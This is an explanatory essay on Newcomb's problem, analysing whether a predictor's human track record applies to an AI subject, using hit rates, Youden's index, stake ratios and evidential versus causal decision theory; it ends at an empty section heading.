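# How accurate is a predictor of humans when its subject is an artificial agent? Newcomb's problem with an untested kind of chooser

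## What does a predictor's record on humans tell an artificial agent?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, you face two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Some time ago, a predictor examined you and forecast your choice. If it expected you to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. It left the box empty if it expected you to take both or to choose at random, for instance by tossing a coin. Nothing you do now will change the contents. You know all of this except what the prediction was.

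The *subject* is the agent whose choice the predictor forecasts. *One-boxing* is taking only the opaque box, and *two-boxing* is taking both boxes. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright write M for the large prize and K for the small sure sum. The ratio r = K/M is 0.001 with the usual amounts.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
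| Subject one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Subject two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing compares likely winnings. The predictor almost certainly foresaw the subject's choice, so a one-boxer almost certainly leaves with $1,000,000 and a two-boxer with $1,000. The argument for two-boxing is that the box is already full or already empty, and in either case taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Nozick set out both arguments for general readers in 1974, in a communication that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, one of his *Scientific American* columns. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in about the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. The remaining 22 proposed cheating or thought the set-up impossible.

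### The premise about similar people

The argument from likely winnings needs a good predictor, but Nozick gave no figure for its accuracy. Later discussions added the percentages, and Schmidtz and Wright say they supplied their 90% for the sake of the calculation. Nozick instead described the predictor's record. It has often forecast your choices and, as far as you know, has never got one wrong. It has also often forecast what other people, many of them similar to you, would do with these same boxes.

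Human readers pass over the last clause, which says that the predictor has been right about people similar to them, because it is true of every human reader to some degree. For an artificial agent of a kind the predictor has never met, that clause is false, and so is the one saying that the predictor has been right about the subject's own past choices. The only evidence left is the predictor's success with humans.

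In the 1974 version, Nozick suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who is "checking a theory of terrestrial psychology" and measures the subject's brain before forecasting. Even an excellent theory of human psychology might not apply to a machine, which has no brain to measure. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) lists conditions for a standard Newcomb problem. The first is that the participants be human beings, and he treats AI participants as an interesting but different problem.

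Suppose a predictor has offered the boxes to 10,000 people and correctly forecast 9,900 of their choices, with 99% accuracy both among those who took one box and among those who took two. Its next subject is an AI system, and nobody has tried the predictor's method on such a system before. The predictor has examined the AI with its usual method, made its forecast and closed the box. The AI knows the rules, the payoffs and the predictor's 99% accuracy, and it knows that all the earlier subjects were human. How likely should it think it is that this forecast is correct?

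An experimenter can avoid the difficulty by setting the predictor's accuracy in advance. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor whose accuracy, α, the designers set anywhere from 0.5 (pure guessing) to 1. This predictor reads the agent's policy directly. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The forecast is therefore correct with probability α whether the agent always one-boxes or always two-boxes. The agent consistently found the best policy for the accuracy it faced. But α applied to that agent by construction, whereas for the untested AI we have only the predictor's success rate on other subjects.

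### Expected value, hit rates and three decision theories

An *expected value* is an average of possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that has a 30% chance of paying $10 and otherwise pays nothing has an expected value of $3. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given another, and swapping the two can change it. A professional basketball player is probably tall, but a tall person is probably not a professional basketball player.

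A lecture note, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), combines the two in a formula. For an act A and two possible states of the opaque box, full and empty, it comes to:

EV(A) = value(A, full) × P(full given A) + value(A, empty) × P(empty given A)

At 99% accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Schmidtz and Wright assume 90% accuracy and get $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The lecture note stipulates a predictor who is "known to be 99% accurate", but the untested AI cannot assume that the predictor's accuracy is known for agents like itself.

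Both probabilities in the formula are conditional on the act, so the calculation needs two figures for the predictor. The *hit rate* a is the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing given that the subject one-boxes, and b is the corresponding probability for two-boxing. Neal recounts a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers and filled a box or left it empty accordingly. They added that 92% of those who had taken only that box so far had found the prize in it, against 17% of those who had taken both boxes. On these figures, a is 0.92 and b is 0.83, since 83% of the two-boxers had found that box empty. The program did not exist, and 65% of the participants one-boxed.

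A phrase like "right 99% of the time" does not fix a and b. Schmidtz and Wright note the philosopher Isaac Levi's point that the phrase can just as naturally mean that 99% of one-box forecasts came true, which does not entail that 99% of one-boxers were forecast correctly. In the case of the untested AI, both hit rates on humans are 0.99 by stipulation, but whether they hold for the AI is an open question.

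Whether a predictor's record on humans applies to an artificial agent is a question about reference classes and transfer. A *reference class* is the group of past cases from which someone takes a probability for the present case. An insurer pricing a policy for a 30-year-old motorcycle courier gets a different accident rate from 30-year-olds than from couriers. *Transfer* means that a predictor's hit rates on one kind of subject hold for another kind. Twenty years of good forecasts in Bergen are not enough to tell whether a weather forecaster would do as well in Nairobi.

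How an AI should use a predictor's hit rate depends on the AI's theory of rational choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) distinguishes the three relevant theories by the question an agent asks under each.

Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the subject chooses the act with the highest expected value, using probabilities conditional on the act. If the predictor is reliable, taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the large prize, so an evidential decision theorist one-boxes.

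Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), the subject chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The act cannot influence the contents of the box, so a causal decision theorist ordinarily two-boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed *functional decision theory* (FDT), under which the subject chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. A good predictor contains a model of the subject, so on this view the output affects both the forecast and the act, and a functional decision theorist one-boxes.

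### Two questions that are easy to run together

What accuracy the AI should assume is a separate question from what it should choose given that accuracy. An evidential and a causal theorist could agree on every figure for the AI and still choose differently. Two evidential theorists could disagree by thirty percentage points about how predictable the AI is and both one-box, because the break-even accuracy at these stakes is barely above one half.

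Neal observes that writers on Newcomb's problem often leave the question about accuracy implicit, and he makes it explicit. He writes R for the success rate that an outside observer would calculate from past cases. But a subject who is deliberating needs the probability that the predictor got *her* right, given her choice and everything she knows about herself. This equals R only if nothing she knows bears on how predictable she is. Living in Paris or having a headache presumably makes no difference, but being a machine might.

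The AI need not assume that the predictor's 99% accuracy applies to it, because it also knows who is in the record. Neal reworks a story about an oracle, Cassandra, who interviews contestants and is right 99% of the time. One contestant has just begun graduate work in philosophy after a career in military intelligence. Neal points out that Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy graduate students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers. If one student in 200 had that background, misjudging all of them would lower her accuracy by half a percentage point.

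He also calculates a milder case. A predictor sorts people by some trait and is right 70% of the time overall. The same people also divide into two groups, of 80% and 20%, which the predictor ignores. A subject knows which group she is in but has no idea how either group tends to choose. She should put the predictor's accuracy at about 0.73 if she is in the larger group and about 0.56 if she is in the smaller. The estimates differ because the predictor relies on what people with her trait have mostly done, and her own choice is only weak evidence of that when her group supplied a fifth of the data.

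A predictor's record on humans contains no data from an AI of a new kind. If we shrink the smaller group in Neal's example to nothing and keep his assumption that one group's habits are no guide to the other's, the accuracy that the smaller group's members should assume falls to exactly 0.50. A more impressive record on humans would not change this. Neal remarks that a subject can more easily think herself an exception to a 90% record than to a 99.99% record, because hardly anyone can be an exception to the latter. His point is sound for members of the population that produced the record, but the AI does not belong to that population.

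The predictor's record on humans can still be relevant to an AI. The figure of 0.50, which would make the forecast no better than a coin toss, assumes that the two groups' habits are unrelated, and that is a substantive claim about AIs and people that needs defending. When Neal instead lets the traits the predictor relies on push both groups in the same direction, and also leaves the subject unsure of the group sizes, the discount shrinks. A subject who merely suspects that hers is the smaller group should then assume an accuracy of about 0.68, close to the overall 0.70.

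Being outside the predictor's record does not settle whether the record applies, either. Neal allows that the organisers might admit only people between 15 and 75 years old. The predictor would then never have assessed anyone like a woman of 76, but nobody would advise her to disregard its success with younger people, because she shares with them nearly everything that could plausibly influence the choice. How much of this a particular AI shares with them is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between systems.

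The record is also evidence about the predictor's method. Neal thinks that sorting people into categories could yield moderate accuracy, but that a figure like 99.99% would require simulating a person's thoughts in detail. Statistics on how philosophy students or Torontonians choose may be useless for forecasting an AI's choice. But if the predictor copies its subject and runs the copy in advance, Neal notes that an AI on an ordinary digital computer would be easier to copy than any human being. Such a predictor's accuracy on the AI could then be higher than 99%.

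## How does the expected value change as accuracy falls toward chance?

The untested AI knows that the predictor was right about 99% of people, and it has reasons to assume a lower figure for itself. If it follows evidential decision theory and the boxes hold the usual amounts, the figure can be very much lower and one-boxing will still have the higher expected value. The break-even point is an accuracy of 50.05%. (A causal decision theorist would ordinarily two-box at any accuracy.)

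### The rule for two hit rates

A one-boxer wins M if the predictor expected her to one-box, and nothing otherwise. The first case has probability a, so the expected value of one-boxing is aM.

A two-boxer always gets K. She also gets M if the predictor wrongly expected her to one-box, which happens with probability 1 − b. Two-boxing therefore has an expected value of K + (1 − b)M.

Subtracting the second value from the first gives:

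aM − K − (1 − b)M = (a + b − 1)M − K

One-boxing has the higher expected value when this difference is above zero, which happens when a + b − 1 is greater than the stake ratio r. Statisticians call a + b − 1 *Youden's index*, or J. So an evidential decision theorist one-boxes when J > r.

The opaque box is full with probability a if the subject one-boxes and with probability 1 − b if she two-boxes. J is the first probability minus the second. MJ is the extra prize money she can expect from the opaque box if she one-boxes, and K is the money she gives up by doing so.

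The fictitious computer program in Shafir and Tversky's experiment has a = 0.92 and b = 0.83, so its J is 0.75. If the boxes held the usual amounts, one-boxing would be worth $920,000 and two-boxing $171,000.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) shows that one-boxing has the higher expected value if and only if the average of the two hit rates exceeds (1 + r)/2. Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives the equivalent condition J > r. Lewis calls the average the "average estimated reliability". The hit rates are the agent's own degrees of belief about the prediction, given each choice, and need not equal any frequency in the predictor's past. An AI that applies the rule therefore has to use the hit rates it expects for itself, even if it has only human data to estimate them from.

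J can be understood by picturing a predictor's forecasts as a mixture, some made by an infallible method and the rest made at random. J equals the fraction made by the infallible method. This idea is older than Youden's name for J. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of how meteorologists learned to score forecasts, traces it to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used that fraction as a measure of success in 1884.

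A predictor with 99% accuracy on both choices has a J of 0.98. It is as if the predictor infallibly predicted 98 subjects in every 100 and tossed a coin for the other two, getting one of them right on average. Subjects whose predictions depend on the coin forgo $1,000 by one-boxing, while the others always find the box full when they one-box. At the usual stakes, one-boxing has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is infallible for more than one subject in a thousand.

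### Falling from 99% to 50%

If the two hit rates are equal, a single accuracy p can stand for both. One-boxing is then worth pM and two-boxing K + (1 − p)M. Setting these equal and solving for p gives the break-even accuracy:

p = (M + K)/2M = $1,001,000/$2,000,000 = 0.5005

| Accuracy p | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 |
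| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |

The expected value of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is (2p − 1)M − K, which is linear in p. Each percentage point of accuracy lost takes $10,000 from the value of one-boxing and adds $10,000 to the value of two-boxing, so the difference falls by $20,000 whether accuracy drops from 99% to 98% or from 52% to 51%. Because of this linearity, an agent that is unsure of p can use its average estimate, which will simplify the calculation when there is doubt about whether accuracy on humans transfers to artificial agents.

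The expected value changes gradually as accuracy falls, but the advice does not. An evidential decision theorist one-boxes at 99% accuracy and still does so at 51%, where she expects to gain only $19,000 more than by two-boxing.

*Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of a collection of essays, describes a predictor who is right only 60% of the time. An evil genius has given you an envelope with a cheque inside, and you must decide whether to pay her £1,000. Years ago she scanned your brain, then wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she expected you to pay and for £1,000 if she expected you to refuse. At 60% accuracy, paying has an expected value of £599,400 and refusing £400,600. An evidential theorist who pays is therefore nearly £200,000 better off, on average, than one who refuses, even though the predictor is wrong four times in ten. Gallow specifies that the genius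 is equally reliable about people who pay and people who refuse, so the 60% figure applies to both.

Even another person can be accurate enough. Lewis imagines two prisoners in separate rooms, each of whom may take $1,000 or leave it. If either leaves the money, the other receives $1,000,000. So each prisoner gets the million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. If the two are at all alike, then each one's choice works as a forecast of the other's, although neither is trying to predict anything. Lewis concedes that the other prisoner is probably not a very exact replica of him, but an exact replica is unnecessary when the required reliability is 50.05%. "This is not a very high standard of reliability," he writes. (Lewis himself would take the thousand however reliable the process was.)

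He also says the prisoners could fall short of this standard by being too unlike each other or by both tending to choose at random. Either could apply to an AI facing a predictor trained on people. If the AI differs from people in every respect that influences the choice, the predictor's training on people doesn't help. If the AI chooses using an unpredictable random number, no predictor could do better than chance, however accurate its model of the AI. In both cases J is zero.

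When J is below r, the evidential and causal calculations both favor taking both boxes. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a case a Newcomb problem. Gallow reports that José Luis Bermúdez reserves the name for decisions on which the evidential and causal theories recommend different choices. By that definition, a predictor with 50% accuracy would not pose a Newcomb problem. Lewis thinks one could fairly call it a version of Newcomb's problem, even though nobody should have any trouble solving it.

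### Below chance

A predictor with an accuracy below 50% still carries information, because the subject can reverse its forecasts. One that was always wrong would be as informative as one that was always right.

Below chance, J is negative and the difference in the table keeps changing at the same rate. Two-boxing is ahead by $21,000 at 49% accuracy and by $201,000 at 40%. If the predictor is always wrong, every one-boxer finds the opaque box empty and every two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000. An evidential decision theorist who believed this would two-box, because her choice would be evidence that the opaque box is full.

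The same thing can happen with medical tests, for which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed his index, J, in 1950. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, a paper on such tests, describes a test with a J of zero as having no diagnostic value and one with a negative J as misleading. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a textbook chapter, recommends fixing a misleading test by swapping its labels, so that "positive" means healthy and "negative" means ill. A Newcomb subject cannot relabel anything, because the organisers have already filled the box or left it empty. She can only choose the act that more often goes with a full box, which is two-boxing when accuracy is below chance.

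A predictor with a good record on people might do worse than chance on an AI if it relied on a trait that accompanies opposite choices in the two populations. Suppose, for illustration, that people who answer slowly mostly two-box, while AIs that answer slowly mostly one-box. A predictor that relied on response times would then be systematically wrong about the AIs. An AI that suspects such a mismatch cannot treat 50% accuracy as the worst case.

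When accuracy is between 50% and 50.05%, J is positive but smaller than r. One-boxing then slightly raises the probability of a full box, but not by enough to make up for the lost $1,000. This range is too narrow to matter when the prize is a thousand times the sure sum, but it can be very wide with other stakes.

### What the stakes do to the threshold

The break-even accuracy is 50.05% because the prize is a thousand times the sure sum. Newcomb's problem doesn't require that ratio, and the break-even accuracy rises as the two amounts get closer. The following table holds K at $1,000 and reduces M.

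| Prize M | Stake ratio r | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| $100,000 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $3,000 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| $2,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $1,001 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |

With a prize of $1,001, even the 99% predictor is not accurate enough, because one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. The prize would have to be above roughly $1,020 for an evidential theorist to one-box with this predictor. If M is no larger than K, then r is at least 1, and she has no reason to give up the sure sum even if the predictor is perfect.

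Doubts about the AI's predictability matter much more when the prize is smaller. In Neal's example of the two groups, a subject in the larger group should assume an accuracy of about 0.73, and one in the smaller group about 0.56. If both hit rates equal these figures and the prize is $10,000, both subjects should one-box on the evidential calculation. If the prize is $3,000, the subject in the larger group should still one-box, but the one in the smaller group should two-box. At the usual stakes, the untested AI needs to establish only that J is a little above zero. At a prize of $3,000, it must establish that at least a third of the gap between the box's two probabilities survives. An argument that the predictor has *some* insight into AIs would not be enough to show that.

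### Diminishing value of money

So far each extra dollar has counted the same, but for most people $1,000 makes more difference if they have nothing than if they are millionaires. Gallow avoids this problem by making the giver an evil genius. You want to deprive her of as much money as possible, and you value every pound she loses equally.

Without such a device, the million is worth less than a thousand times as much as the thousand. Lewis notes that r would then be "perhaps somewhat more" than 0.001. To see how much more, suppose that the subject has $50,000 and that the value of her wealth is its natural logarithm. This is a common assumption in economics, and it means that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. Her expected values are now:

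One-boxing: p ln(1,050,000) + (1 − p) ln(50,000)

Two-boxing: p ln(51,000) + (1 − p) ln(1,051,000)

The two are equal when p is about 0.5017. The threshold has risen by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

The break-even accuracy rises so little because the million is still a very large gain. On the logarithmic scale, going from $50,000 to $1,050,000 adds about 3.04. The extra $1,000 adds about 0.020 if the opaque box is empty and only 0.001 if it is full, because the subject is then already rich. Near the break-even point, each case has a probability of about one half, so the $1,000 adds about 0.0104 on average. Dividing that by 3.04 gives an effective r of about 0.0034.

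A poorer subject needs a more accurate predictor before one-boxing gives her the higher expected utility. With the same logarithmic utility, a subject who has only $1,000 breaks even at about 52.6% accuracy, and one who has only $100 at about 57.5%. These are extreme cases, and 60% accuracy would still be enough for all of these subjects.

When value is not proportional to money, the rule J > r is only approximately correct. For the subject with $50,000, a change in a counts slightly more than an equal change in b, but the weights differ by less than 1%, so the subject could still use J with little risk of error. For the AI, the threshold depends on how it values money. If it manages a large fund, an extra $1,000 may be worth the same to it whether or not it wins the million, and the threshold stays at 50.05%. If it needs exactly $1,000 to complete its task and has no use for more, the million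 is worth no more to it than the thousand, so r is 1 and no predictor could be accurate enough to satisfy the rule.

### Headline accuracy

A predictor's *headline accuracy* is the share of all its past predictions that were right. People usually mean this when they call a predictor "90% accurate", but it is the wrong number to use in the expected value calculation.

If 90% of a population one-boxes, a predictor who knows nothing about any individual can be right 90% of the time by predicting one-boxing for everyone. Her hit rate is 1 on one-boxers and 0 on two-boxers, so J = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Because she fills every opaque box, all one-boxers get $1,000,000 and all two-boxers get $1,001,000. A subject who assumed she was 90% accurate for either choice would expect one-boxing to be $799,000 better, but it is $1,000 worse.

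In real groups, a predictor can beat 50% accuracy by making the same guess for everyone. Guessing "one-box" for every reader who wrote to Gardner's column with a definite preference would have been correct 71% of the time. In Shafir and Tversky's experiment, the same guess would have been correct for 65% of participants. A predictor with 70% accuracy on people like these may therefore be unable to tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

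Something very similar happened in weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the United States, and reported that well over 95% had been correct. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster could do better without studying the weather, by predicting "no tornado" every time. According to Murphy, that would have been right 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.6% for Finley's 2,803 forecasts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, adds that 72% of his tornado warnings were false alarms.

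| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

But Finley's forecasts did show skill. He foresaw 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 0.549, and was right about 2,680 of the 2,752 quiet periods, a hit rate of 0.974. These rates give him a score of 0.523 on Peirce's measure, J. Somebody who never forecast a tornado would have had a higher overall accuracy but a J of zero. Gilbert suggested a different correction, which subtracted lucky hits and gave Finley a score of 0.216. Unlike J, that score depends on how common tornadoes are, even if the forecaster's two hit rates stay the same. J also determines which act has the higher expected value in Newcomb's problem.

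The relationship between headline accuracy and the hit rates is simple. If s is the share of subjects who one-box, then:

headline accuracy = a × s + b × (1 − s)

*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the same formula for medicine, where s is the share of patients who have the disease. When s is one half, the formula gives the plain average of the two hit rates. So a predictor's overall accuracy matches Lewis's average only if the subjects divide evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing, or if the two hit rates are equal.

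Consider a predictor that is very good at recognising one-boxers and mediocre at recognising two-boxers, with a = 0.98 and b = 0.60.

| Share who one-box | Headline accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.2% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 79.0% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 67.6% | 0.58 |

For every subject in all three populations, one-boxing has an expected value of $980,000 and two-boxing $401,000, a difference of $579,000. Someone who put the headline accuracy into the formula for equal hit rates would get a difference of $883,000 in the first population and $351,000 in the third. At the usual stakes, she would one-box in both. If the prize were $2,000, however, she would one-box only if the accuracy were above 75%. The headline accuracy for the third population is below that, so she would two-box, although J is above 0.5 and one-boxing still has the higher expected value.

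A predictor can be less accurate on AIs than on people without being worse at recognising either choice. Suppose that 90% of people one-box but only 20% of AIs do, and that the predictor's overall accuracy falls from 94.2% on people to 67.6% on AIs. Its hit rates for one-boxers and two-boxers could still be the same in both groups. The whole drop could come from AIs two-boxing more often, because this predictor recognises two-boxers less reliably.

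High headline accuracy guarantees a high J if both choices are common in the record. J is lowest when every mistake is about a subject who made the rarer choice, so if a share e of all forecasts were wrong and a share m of subjects made the rarer choice, J is at least 1 − e/m. With 1% of forecasts wrong and 35% of subjects two-boxing, J is at least 0.97. With 1% wrong and 2% two-boxing, this lower bound falls to 0.5. With 10% wrong and 10% two-boxing, it falls to zero, which is the J of someone who writes "one-box" on every form.

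Another weakness of a lopsided record is that it contains few cases of the rarer choice. If 99% of the predictor's 10,000 human subjects had one-boxed, the estimate of b would rest on the other 100. If all 10,000 had one-boxed, b could not be estimated, because the record would contain no data on what happens to people who take both boxes.

Two predictors with different hit rates can also have the same J. *Binary diagnostic tests* gives the example of hit rates of 0.9 and 0.7, which produce a J of 0.6 in either order. With the usual amounts, a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 make one-boxing worth $900,000 and two-boxing $301,000. With the hit rates reversed, the figures are $700,000 and $101,000. Either choice is worth more with the first predictor, because it fills the box more often, but one-boxing is ahead by $599,000 in both cases.

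J weights the two hit rates equally, which is often a drawback in medicine, where missing a cancer may be much worse than alarming a healthy patient. In Newcomb's problem the weights are equal when value is proportional to money, because a wrong prediction loses M for a one-boxer and gains M for a two-boxer.

### Given the choice, or given the prediction?

Suppose the record is split into two figures, both 90%. The ambiguity Levi noted in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) remains. The figures could be the hit rates a and b, which give the probability of the prediction given the choice, or the shares of one-box and two-box forecasts that came true, which give the probability of the choice given the prediction. Schmidtz and Wright use the hit rates throughout, as the standard calculation requires.

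The two can be far apart. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people one-box, the other 100 two-box, and both hit rates are 0.9.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject one-boxes | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Subject two-boxes | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The rows show that the predictor correctly forecast 90% of each group. The columns show that 810 of its 820 one-box forecasts were right, or nearly 99%, but only 90 of its 180 two-box forecasts were, or half. This is because there were so many one-boxers that the 10% it got wrong equaled the number of two-boxers it got right.

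The subject needs the rows because she has not seen the forecast and wants to know, for each choice, what the predictor will have expected if she makes it. A bystander who had seen the forecast and wanted to bet on the choice would need the columns instead. If the subject read "two-box forecasts are right half the time" as a hit rate of 0.5 on two-boxers, she would value two-boxing at $501,000 when it is really worth $101,000.

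The mistake can also make a nearly useless predictor look impressive. Suppose that 90% of a predictor's forecasts of each kind come true, and that it expects 99% of its subjects to one-box. Out of 10,000 people, it forecasts one-boxing for 9,900, of whom 990 two-box, and two-boxing for 100, of whom 90 two-box. It has correctly forecast only 90 of the 1,080 two-boxers, so its hit rate on them is about 0.08, and J is also about 0.08. A predictor with the same 90% record that forecast each choice equally often would have a J of 0.8. At the usual stakes, an evidential theorist should one-box with either predictor. If the prize is $10,000, however, one-boxing requires a J above 0.1, so she should two-box with the first.

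Both readings can be true at once only in special circumstances. Jeffrey, in *Decision*, proves that the probabilities in the two directions together determine how likely the subject is to make each choice. Write q for the probability that a subject one-boxes given that the predictor expected it. In the notation used here, his result is:

P(one-boxing)/P(two-boxing) = q(1 − b)/((1 − q)a)

If a, b and q are all 0.9, the right-hand side is 1, so a subject who accepts all three figures must consider herself equally likely to one-box and to two-box. Jeffrey objects that a decision problem should not contain this information. As people deliberate, their probability of choosing an option changes until it is close to 0 or 1. In an ordinary decision problem, a and b stay fixed during this process and q changes with the subject's inclination. A description that fixes all three prevents her from making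 up her mind. Jeffrey takes this as a reason to doubt that Newcomb problems described this way are genuine decision problems. A subject can avoid the objection by taking only the two hit rates as given, which are all she needs to calculate the expected values.

The same distinction applies to medical tests for rare diseases. A test can correctly classify 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people, yet most of its positive results can be false. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, a paper on Youden's index, illustrates this with a simulation of 500,000 hypothetical sets of test results. Changing how common the disease was changed the share of positive and negative results that were correct, but not the share of sick and healthy people the test classified correctly.

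The same caution applies when a predictor moves from people to AIs. Suppose both hit rates are 0.9 in each population, and again that 90% of people and 20% of AIs one-box. Among people, nearly 99% of its one-box forecasts are correct. Among 1,000 AIs, it forecasts one-boxing for 180 of the 200 one-boxers and 80 of the 800 two-boxers, so only 69% of its one-box forecasts are correct. The accuracy of its two-box forecasts rises from 50% to 97%. An observer would think the predictor had lost much of its skill after seeing only the one-box forecasts, or had greatly improved after seeing only the two-box forecasts. To find out whether the hit rates had carried over, the observer would have to sort the AIs by their actual choices and count the correct forecasts in each group.

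## Does accuracy matter on every theory of rational choice?

An evidential decision theorist one-boxes when J > r. A causal theorist who is sure that the contents of the boxes are already fixed takes both boxes, whatever the predictor's record. A functional theorist can use a version of the rule, but she counts only some of the ways a forecast can match a choice. Even an evidential theorist may find that her own J is far below the J in the record, if she knows enough about herself.

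### Causal decision theory

Suppose a causal theorist thinks that the opaque box is full with probability c. Nothing she does now can influence the contents, so she uses the same c for both acts:

One-boxing: cM

Two-boxing: cM + K

Two-boxing is ahead by K for every value of c. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment goes through this calculation for a subject who is 99% confident that the forecast was correct, whichever choice she makes. She still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, as she would if her confidence were 50% or 10%.

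Accuracy affects how much she expects to win, though it cannot change her choice once the boxes are closed. If she faces the 99% predictor and knows that she will two-box, she should put c at 0.01 and expect $11,000. If the predictor tossed a coin, she would expect $501,000. Swapping the 99% predictor for the coin before the game would therefore be worth up to $490,000 to her.

An AI doesn't need to know whether the predictor's record on people carries over to AIs if it is certain that causal decision theory is correct and that the organisers have described the game truthfully. But certainty about the organisers' description is hard to justify. Schmidtz and Wright point out that the subject has only someone's word that her choice cannot affect the box. They imagine that the predictor moonlights as a stage magician and that the subject can hear someone moving about under the stage.

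Let g be the probability she gives to her choice really influencing the contents, with hit rates a and b if it does. If it doesn't, c is the same for both acts and cancels out. The expected value of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is then:

gJM − K

So a causal theorist with this doubt one-boxes when J > r/g. Against the 99% predictor, with the usual amounts, g has to be only slightly above one in a thousand. If she is 99% sure that the game is honest, the expected payoff from one-boxing is $8,800 higher. If the large prize were $10,000, she would one-box only if she thought the chance of influence was above about 10%.

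Gallow reports that Huw Price and Yang Liu want the subject to regard her decision as a cause of the earlier prediction, even in an honest game. On their view, agents project causation onto the world from facts about which acts are effective means to an end. If they are right, she should be sure of an influence, so g is 1 and the causal theorist applies the evidential rule unchanged.

### Committing before the forecast

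A causal theorist also needs the hit rates if she can act before the predictor does. Suppose an AI will face the predictor tomorrow and can bind itself today, for instance by asking its developer to fix its response. Because the binding comes before the examination, it can influence the forecast. The expected value of binding itself to an act then equals the value the evidential calculation gives for that act, so the AI should bind itself to one-box when J > r.

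The two camps agree on this. Schwarz defends two-boxing in *Why ain'cha rich?*, but he writes that anyone who could decide before the prediction whether to reason causally about the boxes should decide not to. He thinks this has no bearing on the choice in Newcomb's problem, which comes long after the prediction. MacAskill (2019) allows both verdicts in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by judging acts and agents separately. The right act can be the one with the best effects, even if the right kind of agent to be is one who would not perform it.

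Under causal decision theory, when you choose can matter even after the prediction has been made. Gallow describes a choice between two vials, one of which contains poison. A predictor who is 60% reliable has put the poison in the vial she expected you to take. For a tiny fee, you can let a coin toss she cannot predict make the choice. If you must decide now between the coin and picking a vial later, causal decision theory implies that you should pay, because your later pick has a 60% chance of being poisoned and the coin's pick has only a 50% chance. If you can choose the left vial, the right vial or the coin now, the theory implies that you should not pay. Gallow explains that a causal theorist considers correlations between her choices and the prediction when she evaluates future options, as an evidential theorist would, but ignores them for the options she has now. He finds it hard to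 see why the two cases should differ. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore need to know the predictor's accuracy whenever it plans ahead.

The hit rates in the test for binding must be the rates that binding would produce. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policy-maker who can impose a decision theory on a whole population, by education or regulation, and wants to know which theory would make people richer. If evidential theorists one-box and causal theorists two-box, imposing the evidential theory does better when Δ > r, where Δ is the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if the policy-maker imposes the causal theory rather than the evidential one.

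This has the same form as J > r, but Δ can be much smaller than J. If a predictor watches eye movements or neural activity, its forecasts could change when a person's way of deciding changes. A predictor that uses age, sex and education might have an excellent record too, but teaching people a new decision theory would not change its forecasts, so Δ would be zero. A laboratory that retrained its model to one-box would likewise gain nothing if the predictor relied on the laboratory's name. J can be calculated from a record of forecasts and choices, but measuring Δ would require changing how the subjects decide and checking whether the forecasts change too.

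### Functional decision theory

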